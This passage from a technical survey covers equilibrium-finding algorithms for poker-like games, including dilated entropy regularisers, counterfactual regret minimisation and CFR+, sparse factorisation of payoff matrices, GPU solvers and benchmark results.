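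Because of this scaling, one pass from the leaves to the root computes a step exactly. Suppose the maximiser's step maximises ⟨g, y⟩ − φ(y), where φ is built from local entropies with all weights equal to 1. For the king, let g be 1 for bet, 0 for check, 0 for check-fold and 1 for check-call. At the last decision point, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(0) and exp(1), which gives 0.27 for folding and 0.73 for calling. The value of this decision is log(1 + e) = 1.31. Adding it to the entry for check gives checking a value of 1.31 at the first decision, against 1 for betting, so the player bets with probability 0.42. The three plans, bet, check-fold and check-call, therefore have probabilities 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42.

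Multiplicative weights on the complete plans gives the same answer, because the plans have total payoffs 1, 0 and 1 and so get probabilities proportional to exp(1), 1 and exp(1). In general, with all weights equal to 1, mirror descent on the treeplex plays exactly the strategies that multiplicative weights would play on the exponentially large table, but takes time linear in the number of sequences.

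### How the bound depends on the tree

The convergence bounds depend on the range of φ divided by its strong-convexity constant. A smaller ratio allows a method to take longer steps safely. For a long time, the known bounds on this ratio were large. Their proofs used the 1-norm for distances between strategies and weights αⱼ that grew with the size of the tree below j. With the weights that Kroer and colleagues proposed, the bound depends only logarithmically on the number of actions per decision, but it still contains a factor of 2^D, where D is the depth of the player's decision tree.

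Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2021) removed this factor in *Better Regularization for Sequential Decision Spaces*. They started from a weighted entropy of the whole vector y, which they could prove strongly convex without going through the tree level by level. They then chose the weights so that this function equals a dilated entropy on valid strategies, which preserves the fast bottom-up step.

*On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* (Fan, Kroer and Farina, 2024) showed that weights of 1 are nearly optimal if the proof uses a better norm. The 1-norm adds up the differences between two strategies over all branches, although a single play of the game follows only one. The new norm weights each difference by the probability that chance and the opponent allow play to reach that branch, and takes the largest total over their possible behaviour. Every strategy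 then has norm 1, whereas its 1-norm can be as large as S, the largest number of sequences that a pure strategy can reach.

The last column of the table gives the ratio for the first player in Kuhn poker, where S = 7 and D = 2, without constant factors in the first two rows.

| Distance-generating function | Ratio | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| dilated entropy, growing weights | 2^D · S² · log₂(actions) | 196 |
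| dilatable global entropy (Farina and colleagues) | S² · log₂(actions) | 49 |
| dilated entropy, weights of 1 | ln(number of plans) | 3.3 |

In this norm, the Lipschitz constant L is at most the largest payoff at any terminal history. The general bound for mirror prox therefore becomes

gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ L · (ln(minimiser's plans) + ln(maximiser's plans))/T.

For Kuhn poker, L = 2 and the bound is 14.9/T, so 1,491 rounds are enough for a gap of 0.01. With ten cards, the table has about 36 million times as many entries, but the bound on the number of rounds is only 3.3 times as large.

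Fan and colleagues also proved that for payoffs between 0 and 1, mirror descent with weights of 1 has regret at most √(2T · ln(number of plans)) against any opponent. They constructed random opponents against whom every algorithm has at least this much regret, up to logarithmic factors. Therefore, no other distance-generating function can have a much better ratio in this norm. The lower bound does not limit what two cooperating players can achieve.

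### Splitting regret across decision points

Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007. It runs a separate regret minimiser, usually regret matching, at each decision point, so it needs no distance-generating function for the whole treeplex.

Let bⱼ be the maximiser's current probabilities at decision point j, and let u = Ax hold the payoffs of the maximiser's sequences against the current x. The local regret minimiser at j receives the counterfactual payoff of each action a,

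Fⱼ[a] = u[ja] + Σ ⟨Fₖ, bₖ⟩,

where the sum runs over the maximiser's next decision points k after a. This is the expected payoff from that branch if the player steers towards j, takes a, and then continues with the current strategy. It includes the probability that chance and the opponent lead to j, but not the player's own.

In Kuhn poker, suppose the maximiser has checked a queen and now faces a bet. The minimiser bets every king and half of the jacks. Folding loses one chip against either card, so its counterfactual payoff is −1/6 − 1/12 = −1/4. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, so its counterfactual payoff is −1/3 + 1/6 = −1/6. The local regret minimiser therefore shifts weight towards calling, however rarely the maximiser checks queens.

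To bound the total regret, compare the current strategy with any fixed strategy y* and switch from one to the other one decision point at a time, starting at the root. When the switch reaches j, the player already uses y* everywhere above it, and so reaches j with own probability y*[pⱼ]. Below j the player still uses the current strategy, which is what Fⱼ assumes. Replacing bⱼ by the corresponding probabilities b*ⱼ therefore changes the payoff by exactly y*[pⱼ]·⟨Fⱼ, b*ⱼ − bⱼ⟩. Summing over decision points and rounds gives

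regret against y* ≤ Σⱼ y*[pⱼ] · Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the local regret at j. Since y*[pⱼ] is at most 1, the total regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets. If all of these grow like √T, the gap of the average strategies shrinks like 1/√T.

With regret matching and at most d actions per decision point, each local regret is at most 2L√(dT), so the gap is at most 2LI·√(d/T), where I counts both players' decision points. In Kuhn poker, L = 2, d = 2 and I = 12, so the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 46 million rounds. Each player holds a given card only a third of the time, so every counterfactual payoff is at most a third of the size assumed, which lowers the number of rounds to about 5 million. This is still more than 3,000 times the bound for mirror prox.

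CFR also handles the tiny counterfactual payoffs at rarely reached decision points, because regret matching is scale invariant. Zhang and Sandholm note that CFR needs memory only in proportion to the number of sequences if the rules allow a program to compute each payoff on demand.

### CFR+ and a gap in its proof

Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ (2014) changes CFR in three ways: it uses regret matching+, weights round t in proportion to t in the average, and updates the players in turn. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used it to essentially solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. The changes take little programming. In the sequence-form implementation of *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026), resetting negative regrets to zero takes one extra statement, and updating the players in turn only changes the order in which the program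 calls their update procedures.

The original proof for CFR+ relied on the identity between regret and the duality gap, which fails when players take turns updating their strategies. *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018) pointed out the error and gave an example in which both players have zero regret but the gap does not shrink. Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018), in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*, restate the example as a game in which the maximiser wins 1 if both players choose action 1, and 0 otherwise. Both players switch between actions 0 and 1 together. Measured against the minimiser's current action, the maximiser wins 1 every second round, which is as much as any fixed action would win. The minimiser's regret is measured against the maximiser's next action, which never matches the minimiser's own, so the minimiser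 never loses anything. Both regrets are zero, but the average strategies are both uniform and have a duality gap of 1/2.

Burch and colleagues repaired the proof by adding the missing term. Suppose the maximiser updates first, so that the minimiser responds to yₜ₊₁ instead of yₜ. With equal weights, adding the two regrets gives

T · gap = R₁ + R₂ − Σ (yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)ᵀAxₜ,

where the average of the maximiser's strategies runs from y₂ to yₜ₊₁ at the final round t = T. The last sum measures how much each update improves the maximiser's payoff against the strategy that the minimiser has just played. In the example it is −T/2, which explains the gap.

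Under regret matching and regret matching+, this improvement is never negative. For a single matrix game, let r and r′ be the regret vectors of regret matching+ before and after an update, and let g be the latest regrets. Since g is perpendicular to r, the improvement equals

⟨r′ − r, g⟩ / (sum of the entries of r′).

An entry of r can rise only if the corresponding entry of g is positive and fall only if that entry is negative, so every term in the inner product is at least zero. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, r changed from (2, 1, 0) to (5/3, 5/3, 5/3) with g = (−1/3, 2/3, 5/3). The formula gives (10/3)/5 = 2/3, which equals the increase in payoff against paper, from −2/3 with the old strategy to 0 with the new, uniform strategy.

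For a game tree, the proof works upwards from the last decisions. The counterfactual payoffs there do not depend on the player's own strategy, so the local update cannot lower the value of any of these decisions. The counterfactual payoffs one level up therefore cannot fall either, and the argument repeats. Burch and colleagues thus recovered the original bound for CFR+, 4LI·√(d/T). This is twice the bound for CFR, although CFR+ is usually much faster.

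### Why alternation speeds CFR up

A common explanation for the speedup is that alternation works like optimism, because the player who updates second sees the move that an optimistic player would have to predict. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) tests this explanation by comparing two versions of regret matching+. In both, the second player learns the first player's new strategy before choosing a reply. The alternating version adds the regrets against the new strategy to the stored vector r. The predictive version uses those regrets for only one reply and stores the regrets against the old strategy instead.

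The information alone does not seem to explain the speedup. If it did, the two versions should perform about equally well, but on 47 matrix games the predictive version's gap after 20,000 rounds was larger by a median factor of 33. In 2-by-2 games, its stored regrets shrank to almost zero, so even a tiny new regret could move all the weight to one action. In the alternating version, the stored regrets accumulated and the strategy moved in ever smaller steps. Storing half of the new regrets brought the predictive version's median gap within a factor of 1.7 of the alternating version's.

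The proof that the two versions stay apart assumes that the alternating player's strategy keeps a minimum distance from the pure strategies. This assumption held in all 60 of the 2-by-2 games tested. Even with it, the proof does not rule out that the predictive player eventually stops returning to pure strategies.

The formula with the improvement term shows where the speedup comes from. On the 47 games, simultaneous updates left a larger gap than alternating ones, by a median factor of about 40. Smaller regrets accounted for a median factor of about 8 and the improvement term for about 4, which do not multiply to 40 because each median was taken separately. Li and Huang prove that, as long as no regret is reset to zero, the accumulated improvement is at least 1/√m times the growth in the standard bound on the first player's regret, where m is that player's number of actions. This guarantee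 can lower the bound by a constant factor, but it does not improve the 1/√T rate or explain why the regrets are smaller.

Fresh information matters a great deal. If the second player responded to a mixture of 99% new strategy and 1% old, the median gap was already 2.6 times as large as with full alternation. In games played in turns, the size of the speedup varied widely:

| Game | Gap with simultaneous updates, relative to alternating |
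|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 119 |
| Leduc poker (six cards, two betting rounds) | 321 |
| liar's dice, 8,177 nodes | 8 |
| liar's dice, 51,176 nodes | 5.1 |
| liar's dice, 294,877 nodes | 3.1 |

In liar's dice, a bidding game with hidden dice, the speedup shrank as the game tree grew, so the results for the two small poker games may not carry over to much larger games. It is still unknown whether alternating regret matching+ has a 1/T guarantee.

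### When CFR has constant regret

IREG-PRM+, a variant of predictive regret matching+, converges at rate 1/T in matrix games. The proof uses the nonnegativity of the sum of the two players' regrets. In CFR, the regrets at the separate decision points lack this property because some of them can be very negative.

Zhang and colleagues replace the plain sum with a weighted one. Let (x*, y*) be an equilibrium, and let wⱼ be the probability with which the equilibrium player's own actions lead to decision point j. The players' regrets against these equilibrium strategies add up to Σ (y*ᵀAxₜ − yₜᵀAx*), which is never negative because each term is at least v − v = 0. The decomposition of regret therefore implies that

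0 ≤ Σⱼ wⱼRⱼ,

where the sum now covers both players' decision points. If every wⱼ is positive, the proof for matrix games still works. It limits how much the strategies move at every decision point, so all local regrets stay below a constant. The average-iterate and best-iterate rates from matrix games then carry over to CFR, both for IREG-PRM+ and for AdOGD. Neither algorithm has to know the weights.

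If some wⱼ is zero, the inequality does not include the regret at j, so the proof does not limit how much the strategy there changes. These changes can alter the opponent's payoffs and keep the opponent's strategy changing too.

A fully mixed equilibrium, in which both players use every action, is sufficient to make all the weights positive, but not necessary. Kuhn poker has no fully mixed equilibrium, because a player who sometimes called a bet with a jack would do better by always folding it. But it has an equilibrium in which the maximiser checks every card at first. Checking leads to all of the maximiser's later decision points, and the minimiser's decision points do not depend on any earlier action by the minimiser, so the theorem applies. It also applies to every game in which each player acts only once, after receiving private information.

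The constants can be large because they contain the inverse of the smallest wⱼ. A decision point that the equilibrium player reaches once in a million plays contributes a factor of a million. Zhang and colleagues leave the question open for games in which every equilibrium avoids some decision point entirely.

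## Experiments on storing and multiplying the payoff matrix

In running-time bounds, the time for a matrix-vector product is proportional to the number of nonzero entries of A. If the entries follow a regular pattern, a program can store the matrix in much less memory and multiply by it in much less time. Poker payoffs have such a pattern because the outcome of a showdown depends only on whose hand ranks higher.

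### A showdown between ranked cards

Suppose each player holds a card with one of k ranks, the higher card wins 1 chip, and equal ranks tie. With four ranks, the payoff matrix W has these rows:

| Maximiser's rank | Payoff against ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −1, −1, −1 | |
| 2 | 1, 0, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

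Only the diagonal is zero, so an ordinary product Wx takes on the order of k² operations. But neighbouring rows differ in just two entries, which gives

(Wx)ᵢ₊₁ = (Wx)ᵢ + xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁.

For x = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the first entry of Wx is −0.9, and the rule then gives the other three entries as −0.6, −0.1 and 0.6. The whole product takes about 3k additions. With 1,326 ranks, the number of possible two-card hands in Texas hold'em, W has nearly 1.8 million nonzeros, while the running sums need about 4,000 additions.

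In real poker the two players cannot hold the same card, so some pairs of hands are impossible. A similar shortcut corrects for this. The total probability of the opposing hands that contain neither card a nor card b is the total for all hands, minus the totals for hands with a and hands with b, plus the probability of the one hand that contains both. Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, use both shortcuts and credit the 2011 ranked scan to Michael Johanson and colleagues.

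### Writing the matrix as sparse factors

CFR can call a procedure that computes these sums. A linear programming solver can't, because it needs its constraints as an explicit matrix. It can still benefit if

A = Â + UVᵀ,

where Â, U and V have far fewer nonzeros in total than A. The minimiser's linear program contains the product Ax. We add new variables w with the constraint w = Vᵀx and replace Ax by Âx + Uw, so the solver never stores A.

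The singular value decomposition, the usual way to factorise a matrix, is designed for low rank rather than sparsity, so its factors can have more nonzeros than the original matrix. Zhang and Sandholm give the example of a matrix with ones on the diagonal and just to the right of it, which has at most two nonzeros per row but completely dense singular vectors.

A matrix can have sparse factors without having low rank, and the showdown matrix W is an example. Let T be the k-by-k matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. W equals 2T minus the all-ones matrix minus the identity, and the all-ones matrix is the product of one column and one row. T has full rank, but its lower left quarter is all ones, so that quarter is the product of a column and a row with k/2 ones each. Removing it leaves two triangles of half the size, which can be split in the same way. The factors contain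 about k log₂ k numbers in total. For k = 1,024, that is about 10,000 numbers, compared with about 525,000 ones in T.

### A greedy factorisation algorithm

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm looks for such blocks without knowing the pattern in advance. It repeatedly searches for a column u and a row vᵀ whose product cancels as many entries of A as possible:

1. Start with a vector u that has a single 1 in a random position.
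2. Keep u fixed. For each column j, look at the ratios Aᵢⱼ/uᵢ of its nonzero entries in the rows where uᵢ is not zero, and let vⱼ be the most common ratio. If this would turn at least as many zeros into nonzeros as it cancels, set vⱼ = 0.
3. Keep v fixed and choose u in the same way. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.
4. If u and v both have more than one nonzero, store them as new columns of U and V and subtract uvᵀ from A. Return to step 1, and stop when failed attempts outnumber successful ones. What remains of A is Â.

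For the triangle T with k = 8, a search that starts from row 4 ends at the block formed by rows 3 to 8 and columns 1 to 5. Subtracting this block cancels 27 of the 36 ones and creates three entries of −1, which leaves 12 nonzeros. The block's two factors add 11 nonzeros, so one step reduces the total from 36 to 23.

Finding the best u and v is NP-hard, and a greedy choice can make later choices worse. In the worst case, the resulting factorisation of an n-by-n matrix is larger than the best one by a factor of order n. The worst-case running time is of order nnz(A)·n², since each pass of the search takes at most quadratic time and may cancel only one entry. On a triangle like T, later blocks get smaller, and the total time is only of order n², the same order as the number of nonzeros. Poker matrices consist of separate blocks of this kind along the diagonal, and a search never leaves the block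 it starts in.

The algorithm can also read A row by row from the rules of the game, without storing it. It must then recompute the part already subtracted each time it reads a row.

### Linear programming against CFR

Zhang and Sandholm first tested 13 games with Gurobi's simplex and interior-point solvers and a general-purpose CFR program, all on a single processor core. The table shows four of the games. CFR times are how long the best of four variants took to reach a gap of 10⁻⁴ (0.007 in the poker endgame), with payoffs scaled to a maximum of 1. Times above two hours are extrapolated.

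| Game | Nonzeros | After factorisation | Simplex | Interior point | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker with 13 ranks | 95,056 | 31,522 | 2.4 s | 0.24 s | 1,823 s |
| goofspiel with 4 cards | 11,136 | no change | 0.7 s | 0.39 s | 51,857 s |
| battleship on a 3-by-2 board | 3,345,408 | no change | over 1,800 s | 20 s | 55,040 s |
| hold'em endgame | 53,585,621 | 481,967 | 295 s | over 1,800 s | 11,893 s |

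The faster of Gurobi's two codes beat CFR in all 13 games. Factorisation cannot explain most of these wins, because it did not compress the payoff matrices of nine games, which were already sparse. It shrank the matrices of the two Leduc games by a factor of 2 to 3 and those of the two hold'em endgames by a factor of about 110.

The CFR program in this test multiplied by the full matrix and did not use the ranking of hands as a shortcut. A second test used a program written specially for poker, which did take that shortcut. It ran discounted CFR, which gives old regrets less weight. The games were eight endgames that Libratus, a program that beat four professional players in 2017, had played. All eight start at the river, the last betting round.

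| Endgame | Nonzeros before and after | Factorisation | Simplex with factors | Simplex without | Memory with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River 7 | 23.1 million, 446,000 | 68 s | 21 s | 81 s | 159 MB, 2.1 GB |
| River 2 | 40.8 million, 662,000 | 125 s | 113 s | 830 s | 208 MB, 3.7 GB |
| River 1 | 58.7 million, 740,000 | 145 s | 364 s | 2,904 s | 259 MB, 5.6 GB |
| River 3 | 60.8 million, 889,000 | 181 s | 410 s | over 3,600 s | 272 MB, not measured |

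If we include the time for factorisation, River 7 took 89 seconds, slightly longer than without factors. River 1 took 509 seconds, less than a fifth of the time without factors.

Zhang and Sandholm gave CFR as much time as factorisation and simplex took together. On the eight river endgames, CFR reached gaps between 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 8 × 10⁻⁴ big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets), whereas simplex reached about 10⁻⁷. This comparison is somewhat unfair to CFR because its program was optimised for endgames that start one round earlier, at the turn. Zhang and Sandholm estimate that this made it about 20 times slower on river endgames. On the one turn endgame they tested, CFR reached a gap of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ with 133 MB of memory. The interior-point code, which was faster than simplex on this endgame, reached 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ with 1.5 GB.

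### Using the known structure of poker

The greedy algorithm spends minutes rediscovering a pattern that follows from the rules of poker. Farina and Sandholm write the pattern down directly. In a river endgame the available bets do not depend on the players' hands. The payoff matrix therefore contains the same small betting table again and again, once for each pair of hands, multiplied by a number that depends only on the pair. With the hands as the outer index, this gives

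A = C ⊗ F + W′ ⊗ S.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. F lists the payoffs when a player folds, and S lists the amounts at stake in a showdown. C contains the probability of each pair of hands, and W′ contains these probabilities multiplied by 1, 0 or −1, depending on who wins.

Both hand matrices have sparse factors. C is a column times a row, apart from a correction for impossible pairs. With five cards on the table, a hand shares a card with only 91 of the 1,081 possible hands (including itself), so the correction is fairly sparse. For W′ there are two techniques. Technique A runs the greedy algorithm on the win-lose matrix of hand against hand, which is far smaller than A. Technique B subtracts neighbouring rows, as in the showdown example. It requires the more general form

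A = Â + UM⁻¹Vᵀ,

where M is a sparse triangular matrix. Computing the running sums means solving a system of equations with M, which takes time proportional to its nonzeros.

The next table shows three of the same endgames, but with the larger choice of bets that Libratus used. The computer had 32 GB of memory.

| Endgame | Nonzeros | Greedy algorithm | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
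| River 7 | 51 million | 1.7 million in 12.5 min | 407,000 in 0.42 s | 274,000 in 0.32 s |
| River 4 | 221 million | 11 million in 2.5 h | 1.26 million in 0.48 s | 776,000 in 0.62 s |
| River 5 | 479 million | out of memory | 2.52 million in 1.02 s | 1.65 million in 0.73 s |

Across the eight endgames, Technique B reduced the number of nonzeros by a factor of 186 to 290. With either technique, Gurobi could compute an exact equilibrium strategy in all eight. River 7 took about 25 seconds, compared with almost nine minutes for the original matrix. The original matrix for River 8, which has 96 million nonzeros, was already too large for Gurobi. River 5 took 7 hours with Technique A and 2.6 hours with Technique B.

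Fewer nonzeros do not guarantee a faster solution. On River 6, Gurobi took 2.6 minutes with the original matrix and 6.1 minutes with the one from the greedy algorithm, not counting the time for the factorisation. On two larger endgames, the greedy factors led to numerical errors that stopped the solver.

The smaller programs also made it possible to compute how well a player can do without randomising. This requires solving an integer program, which is much harder than solving a linear one. Farina and Sandholm found that the best deterministic strategies guarantee at least 98.26% of the game's value in all eight endgames, though four of the runs used a smaller set of bets.

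First-order methods also benefit from the factors, since each matrix-vector product becomes a few sparse ones. Farina and Sandholm ran discounted CFR on a laptop GPU, a Quadro T2000. With Technique A, it was faster than the poker-specific program on 16 processor threads. On every endgame, it reached an average exploitability (half the duality gap) suitable for play against top professionals within five to six seconds, including factorisation. Technique B has smaller factors but was consistently slower here because it also requires solving the triangular system.

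### CFR as sparse matrix operations

Besides computing payoffs, each iteration of CFR goes down each player's decision tree to compute probabilities and back up to compute regrets. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* turns these steps into sparse matrix products as well. Each level of the tree has its own matrix, whose nonzeros are the current probabilities of the actions that lead from that level to the next. Multiplying by these matrices from the top down gives the probabilities of whole sequences of actions, and multiplying from the bottom up gives the payoffs used to compute regrets at each decision point. A further matrix, of zeros and ones, adds up the positive regrets at each decision point so that the method can rescale them to probabilities.

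The number of operations in the tree steps stays proportional to the size of the decision trees. The longest chain of operations that must run in sequence grows only with the tree's height times the logarithm of the largest number of branches at any node. Wide trees therefore suit a GPU with thousands of cores. In the tests, the sparse-matrix method on an RTX 4090 was competitive in speed with the C++ version of CFR in OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games and algorithms, running on a CPU. The table gives the times per iteration, including those for the same sparse-matrix method without parallelism.

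| Game | Nodes | OpenSpiel | Sparse matrices, not parallel | Sparse matrices on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 58 | 0.039 ms | 0.79 ms | 14.3 ms |
| Leduc poker | 9,400 | 13.4 ms | 51.3 ms | 25.2 ms |
| liar's dice | 290,000 | 60.8 ms | 1,310 ms | 38.6 ms |
| large battleship | 52 million | 89,600 ms | 19,600 ms | 22.0 ms |

The GPU takes about the same time for every game, so it is roughly 360 times slower than OpenSpiel on Kuhn poker and 4,100 times faster on the largest battleship game. The paper's introduction gives a lower maximum speedup of 3,413. Parallelism accounts for a factor of about 900 in the battleship result. The remaining factor of 4.6 comes from differences between the programs that are unrelated to the GPU.

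### Compiling the game in advance

A GPU that finishes each small operation within microseconds spends much of its time waiting for the next instruction. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) reduces this waiting. The tree, the information sets and the chance probabilities stay the same in every iteration, and only the strategies, regrets and payoffs computed from them change. Before the first iteration, the program therefore converts the game into fixed lists of edges, grouped by depth, and multiplies the chance probabilities into the final payoffs. Each iteration then processes each level of the tree in a few large batches. The program also records the whole sequence of GPU operations and replays it with a single instruction.

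On a hold'em subgame that starts at the turn, with 434,000 states, the conversion made an iteration 19 times faster than in the unoptimised version. Replaying the recording gave another factor of 1.6. Li and Huang then compared their program on an A100 GPU with the sparse-matrix program on the same GPU and with LiteEFG, a C++ library that uses one processor thread. The times are again in milliseconds per iteration:

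| Game | GPU-CFR | The same method on 8 processor threads | Sparse matrices on a GPU | LiteEFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.113 | 0.177 | 9.06 | 0.008 |
| Leduc poker | 0.304 | 0.612 | 12.9 | 1.23 |
| hold'em turn subgame | 0.397 | 5.36 | 11.9 | 102 |
| liar's dice | 0.556 | 4.38 | 16.5 | 103 |
| battleship | 0.380 | 3.14 | 14.4 | 81.0 |

Across eight games, GPU-CFR was 30 to 80 times faster than the sparse-matrix program. Even without a GPU, the compiled version was faster on all eight. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with OpenSpiel, because both programs ran the same update rule on the same hardware. On six games, the faster iterations also let GPU-CFR reach fixed levels of exploitability between 3.8 and 44 times sooner.

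GPU-CFR lost its advantage on the largest game that both programs solved, Libratus endgame 4 with all possible hands. It took 13.4 ms per iteration, and the sparse-matrix program took 11.8 ms. Nearly all of the 36 million states in this game are final outcomes, so evaluating payoffs takes most of the time and a better schedule for the rest of the tree helps little. Neither program uses the ranking of hands that made Farina and Sandholm's factors so small.

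GPU results also vary from run to run, because the processor may add the same numbers in a different order and regret matching can amplify the rounding errors. Li and Huang repeated 16 combinations of game and update rule eight times each. The final exploitability varied by 3.5% in the median case and by 65% in the worst.

*Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* splits the work between five CPU threads, which handle the tree and the ranked showdowns, and a GPU, which runs a neural network to estimate payoffs where the program cuts the tree off. On a DGX Spark desktop computer, Li and Huang measured 47 to 54 ms per iteration after the first betting round, for a tree with over a billion histories. This is 3.3 to 3.4 times faster than with one thread and allows about 100 iterations in five seconds.

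### Games without a pattern, and games solved once

The large savings in storage all come from poker. Farina and Sandholm acknowledge as a weakness of their techniques that no other game of practical interest is known to have the Kronecker structure. Li and Huang suggest storing the matrix and factorising it for games without ranked hands, but they tested only poker. An n-by-n matrix of independent random payoffs has n² free numbers, so in general no exact factorisation can store it in many fewer. There may be many dense games whose matrices are less structured than poker's but more structured than random ones. The 13 games that Zhang and Sandholm tested provide little evidence about them, because all of those games apart from poker had sparse matrices to begin with.

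Preparation time matters most when a program solves a game only once. For endgame 4, GPU-CFR took 166 seconds to read the game, 125 seconds to compile it, and about 13 seconds to run 1,000 iterations. The sparse-matrix program took 399 seconds just to read the same file. A poker program that solves the same tree many times with new hand probabilities has to prepare it only once. Over 100 such solves, Li and Huang measured an average of 16.5 seconds per solve, including preparation, compared with an estimated 304 seconds if the program rebuilt the game each time.

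## Experiments: which algorithm wins on benchmark games and in poker solvers

To benchmark algorithms, researchers run them on the same games and plot the duality gap against the amount of work. Many of the standard games are small, such as Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice. Researchers also use Goofspiel, Battleship, matrices with random entries, and endgames from real poker matches, which can have over 100 million final outcomes. In poker, the gap is usually measured in mbb, thousandths of the big blind, and 1 mbb is a common target.

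Besides the algorithm, the result depends on how the rounds are weighted in the average, because early strategies are poor. If all rounds count equally, the first half of a run makes up half of the average. If round t has weight t, as in CFR+, the first half's share falls to a quarter, and with weight t² it falls to an eighth. The weights do not affect play, so two curves in a benchmark may come from the same sequence of strategies. The result also depends on whether the players update in turn. The ranking can change with whether the horizontal axis shows rounds, gradient evaluations or seconds, since a round with a look-ahead step needs twice as many gradient evaluations as one without.

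### The excessive gap technique on two poker endgames

Nesterov's excessive gap technique is guaranteed to converge at a rate of 1/T and CFR only at 1/√T, yet poker programs have used CFR. *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2018) compares them on two river endgames that Libratus had played. The smaller endgame has 54 million final outcomes, and the players' strategy vectors have about 43,000 and 86,000 entries. The larger one has 176 million outcomes and vectors of about 140,000 entries each. All the programs ran on the same GPU, and all the CFR variants used alternating updates.

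The table shows roughly how much work each method needed to reach 1 mbb on the smaller endgame. The gradient counts in the first, second and fourth rows are products of the other two columns.

| Method | Iterations | Gradients per iteration | Gradients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR with regret matching | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 |
| CFR with regret matching+, equal weights | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 |
| CFR+ (the same with weights t) | 400 | 2 | 800 |
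| excessive gap technique, standard steps | 3,000 | 3 | 9,000 |
| excessive gap technique, long steps | 400 | at least 4 | 1,800 |

The second and third rows differ only in the weights of the average, so the weights alone account for a factor of more than seven. Whether the excessive gap technique beats CFR with regret matching+ therefore depends on the weights used in CFR's average.

The last two rows differ mainly in their step sizes. In step t, the standard rule reduces one player's smoothing by a fraction 2/(t + 3), which guarantees that the method's central inequality still holds. The long-step version starts with a fraction of one half and keeps using it, checking the inequality after every step. If the check fails, the program goes back and tries a smaller fraction, which happened about 15 times in these runs. Each check requires an extra gradient computation.

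On the larger endgame, the standard version was the slowest of the five methods. CFR+ and the long-step version again reached 1 mbb after about 400 iterations each, but CFR+ needed slightly less than half as many gradient computations. On the smaller endgame, however, CFR+ began to slow down towards the end of the run. The excessive gap technique keeps its 1/T guarantee at every accuracy, so it might overtake CFR+ if the target were much stricter than 1 mbb.

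Kroer and colleagues did not test mirror prox on these endgames, and an earlier attempt with a version that samples gradients had no practical success. A solver can also combine the two families. *Convergence analysis and acceleration of the smoothing methods for solving extensive-form games* (2023) reports that a smoothing method started from a CFR+ solution converged faster than CFR+ on three games.

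### Predictive regret matching+ and its rivals

By the 2020s, predictive regret matching+ (PRM+) had become the best-performing method on most benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with discounted CFR and two methods of their own: IREG-PRM+, a variant of PRM+ in which the length of the regret vector cannot fall, and AdOGD, an adaptive gradient method. They ran PRM+ and the two new methods with simultaneous updates, with alternating updates and with a look-ahead step. The games were Kuhn and Leduc poker, liar's dice, Goofspiel with four cards, Battleship on a 2-by-3 board, and the 3-by-3 game on which PRM+ slows down.

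No algorithm was best on every game. The new methods had their clearest advantage with simultaneous updates, where their last iterates seemed to converge linearly while those of PRM+ did not. Alternating updates generally helped the new methods, but much less than they helped PRM+. In a few cases, the new methods were slightly faster with simultaneous updates. Overall, AdOGD did about as well as PRM+, and IREG-PRM+ did as well or better.

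The last iterate was often much better than the average, even though the average covered only the most recent half of the rounds. Most of the methods therefore eventually overtook discounted CFR, whose last iterate did not converge linearly. The exception was Leduc poker, where the average strategy of discounted CFR stayed slightly ahead.

The plots make some methods look better than they are in two ways. Each curve shows the smallest gap so far, so it hides any later rise when the last iterate oscillates. The horizontal axis counts gradient evaluations, which leaves out the time each update takes. A comparison in seconds would favour PRM+ more, because its updates are simpler.

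Leduc poker also stands out in Li and Huang's experiments. They compared alternating regret matching+, which makes no predictions, with simultaneous PRM+, in which both players predict. Values below 1 in the table mean that PRM+ had the smaller gap.

| Games | Gap of simultaneous PRM+ relative to alternating regret matching+ |
|---|---|
| 47 matrix games after 20,000 rounds (median) | 0.13 |
| the same games after 200,000 rounds (median) | 0.005 |
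| Kuhn poker | 0.07 |
| Leduc poker | 19 to 70 (range for three predictive methods) |
| liar's dice, 51,176 nodes | 2.0 |
| liar's dice, 294,877 nodes | 1.6 |

On the matrix games, PRM+'s advantage grew from a factor of about 8 to about 200 when the run was ten times longer. But on badly conditioned matrices, where the largest singular value was 10⁷ or 10⁸ times the smallest, PRM+'s median gap was about three to four times that of alternating regret matching+.

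Most programs that use PRM+ combine prediction with alternation. Compared with simultaneous regret matching+ on the 47 matrix games, alternation alone reduced the gap by a median factor of about 42, prediction alone by about 260, and both together by about 8,300. But on the largest liar's dice tree, adding prediction to alternation made the gap 13% larger. Large gains on matrix games are therefore weak evidence of how an algorithm will perform on games played in turns, and two small poker games can produce opposite results.

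### A second-order method for high accuracy

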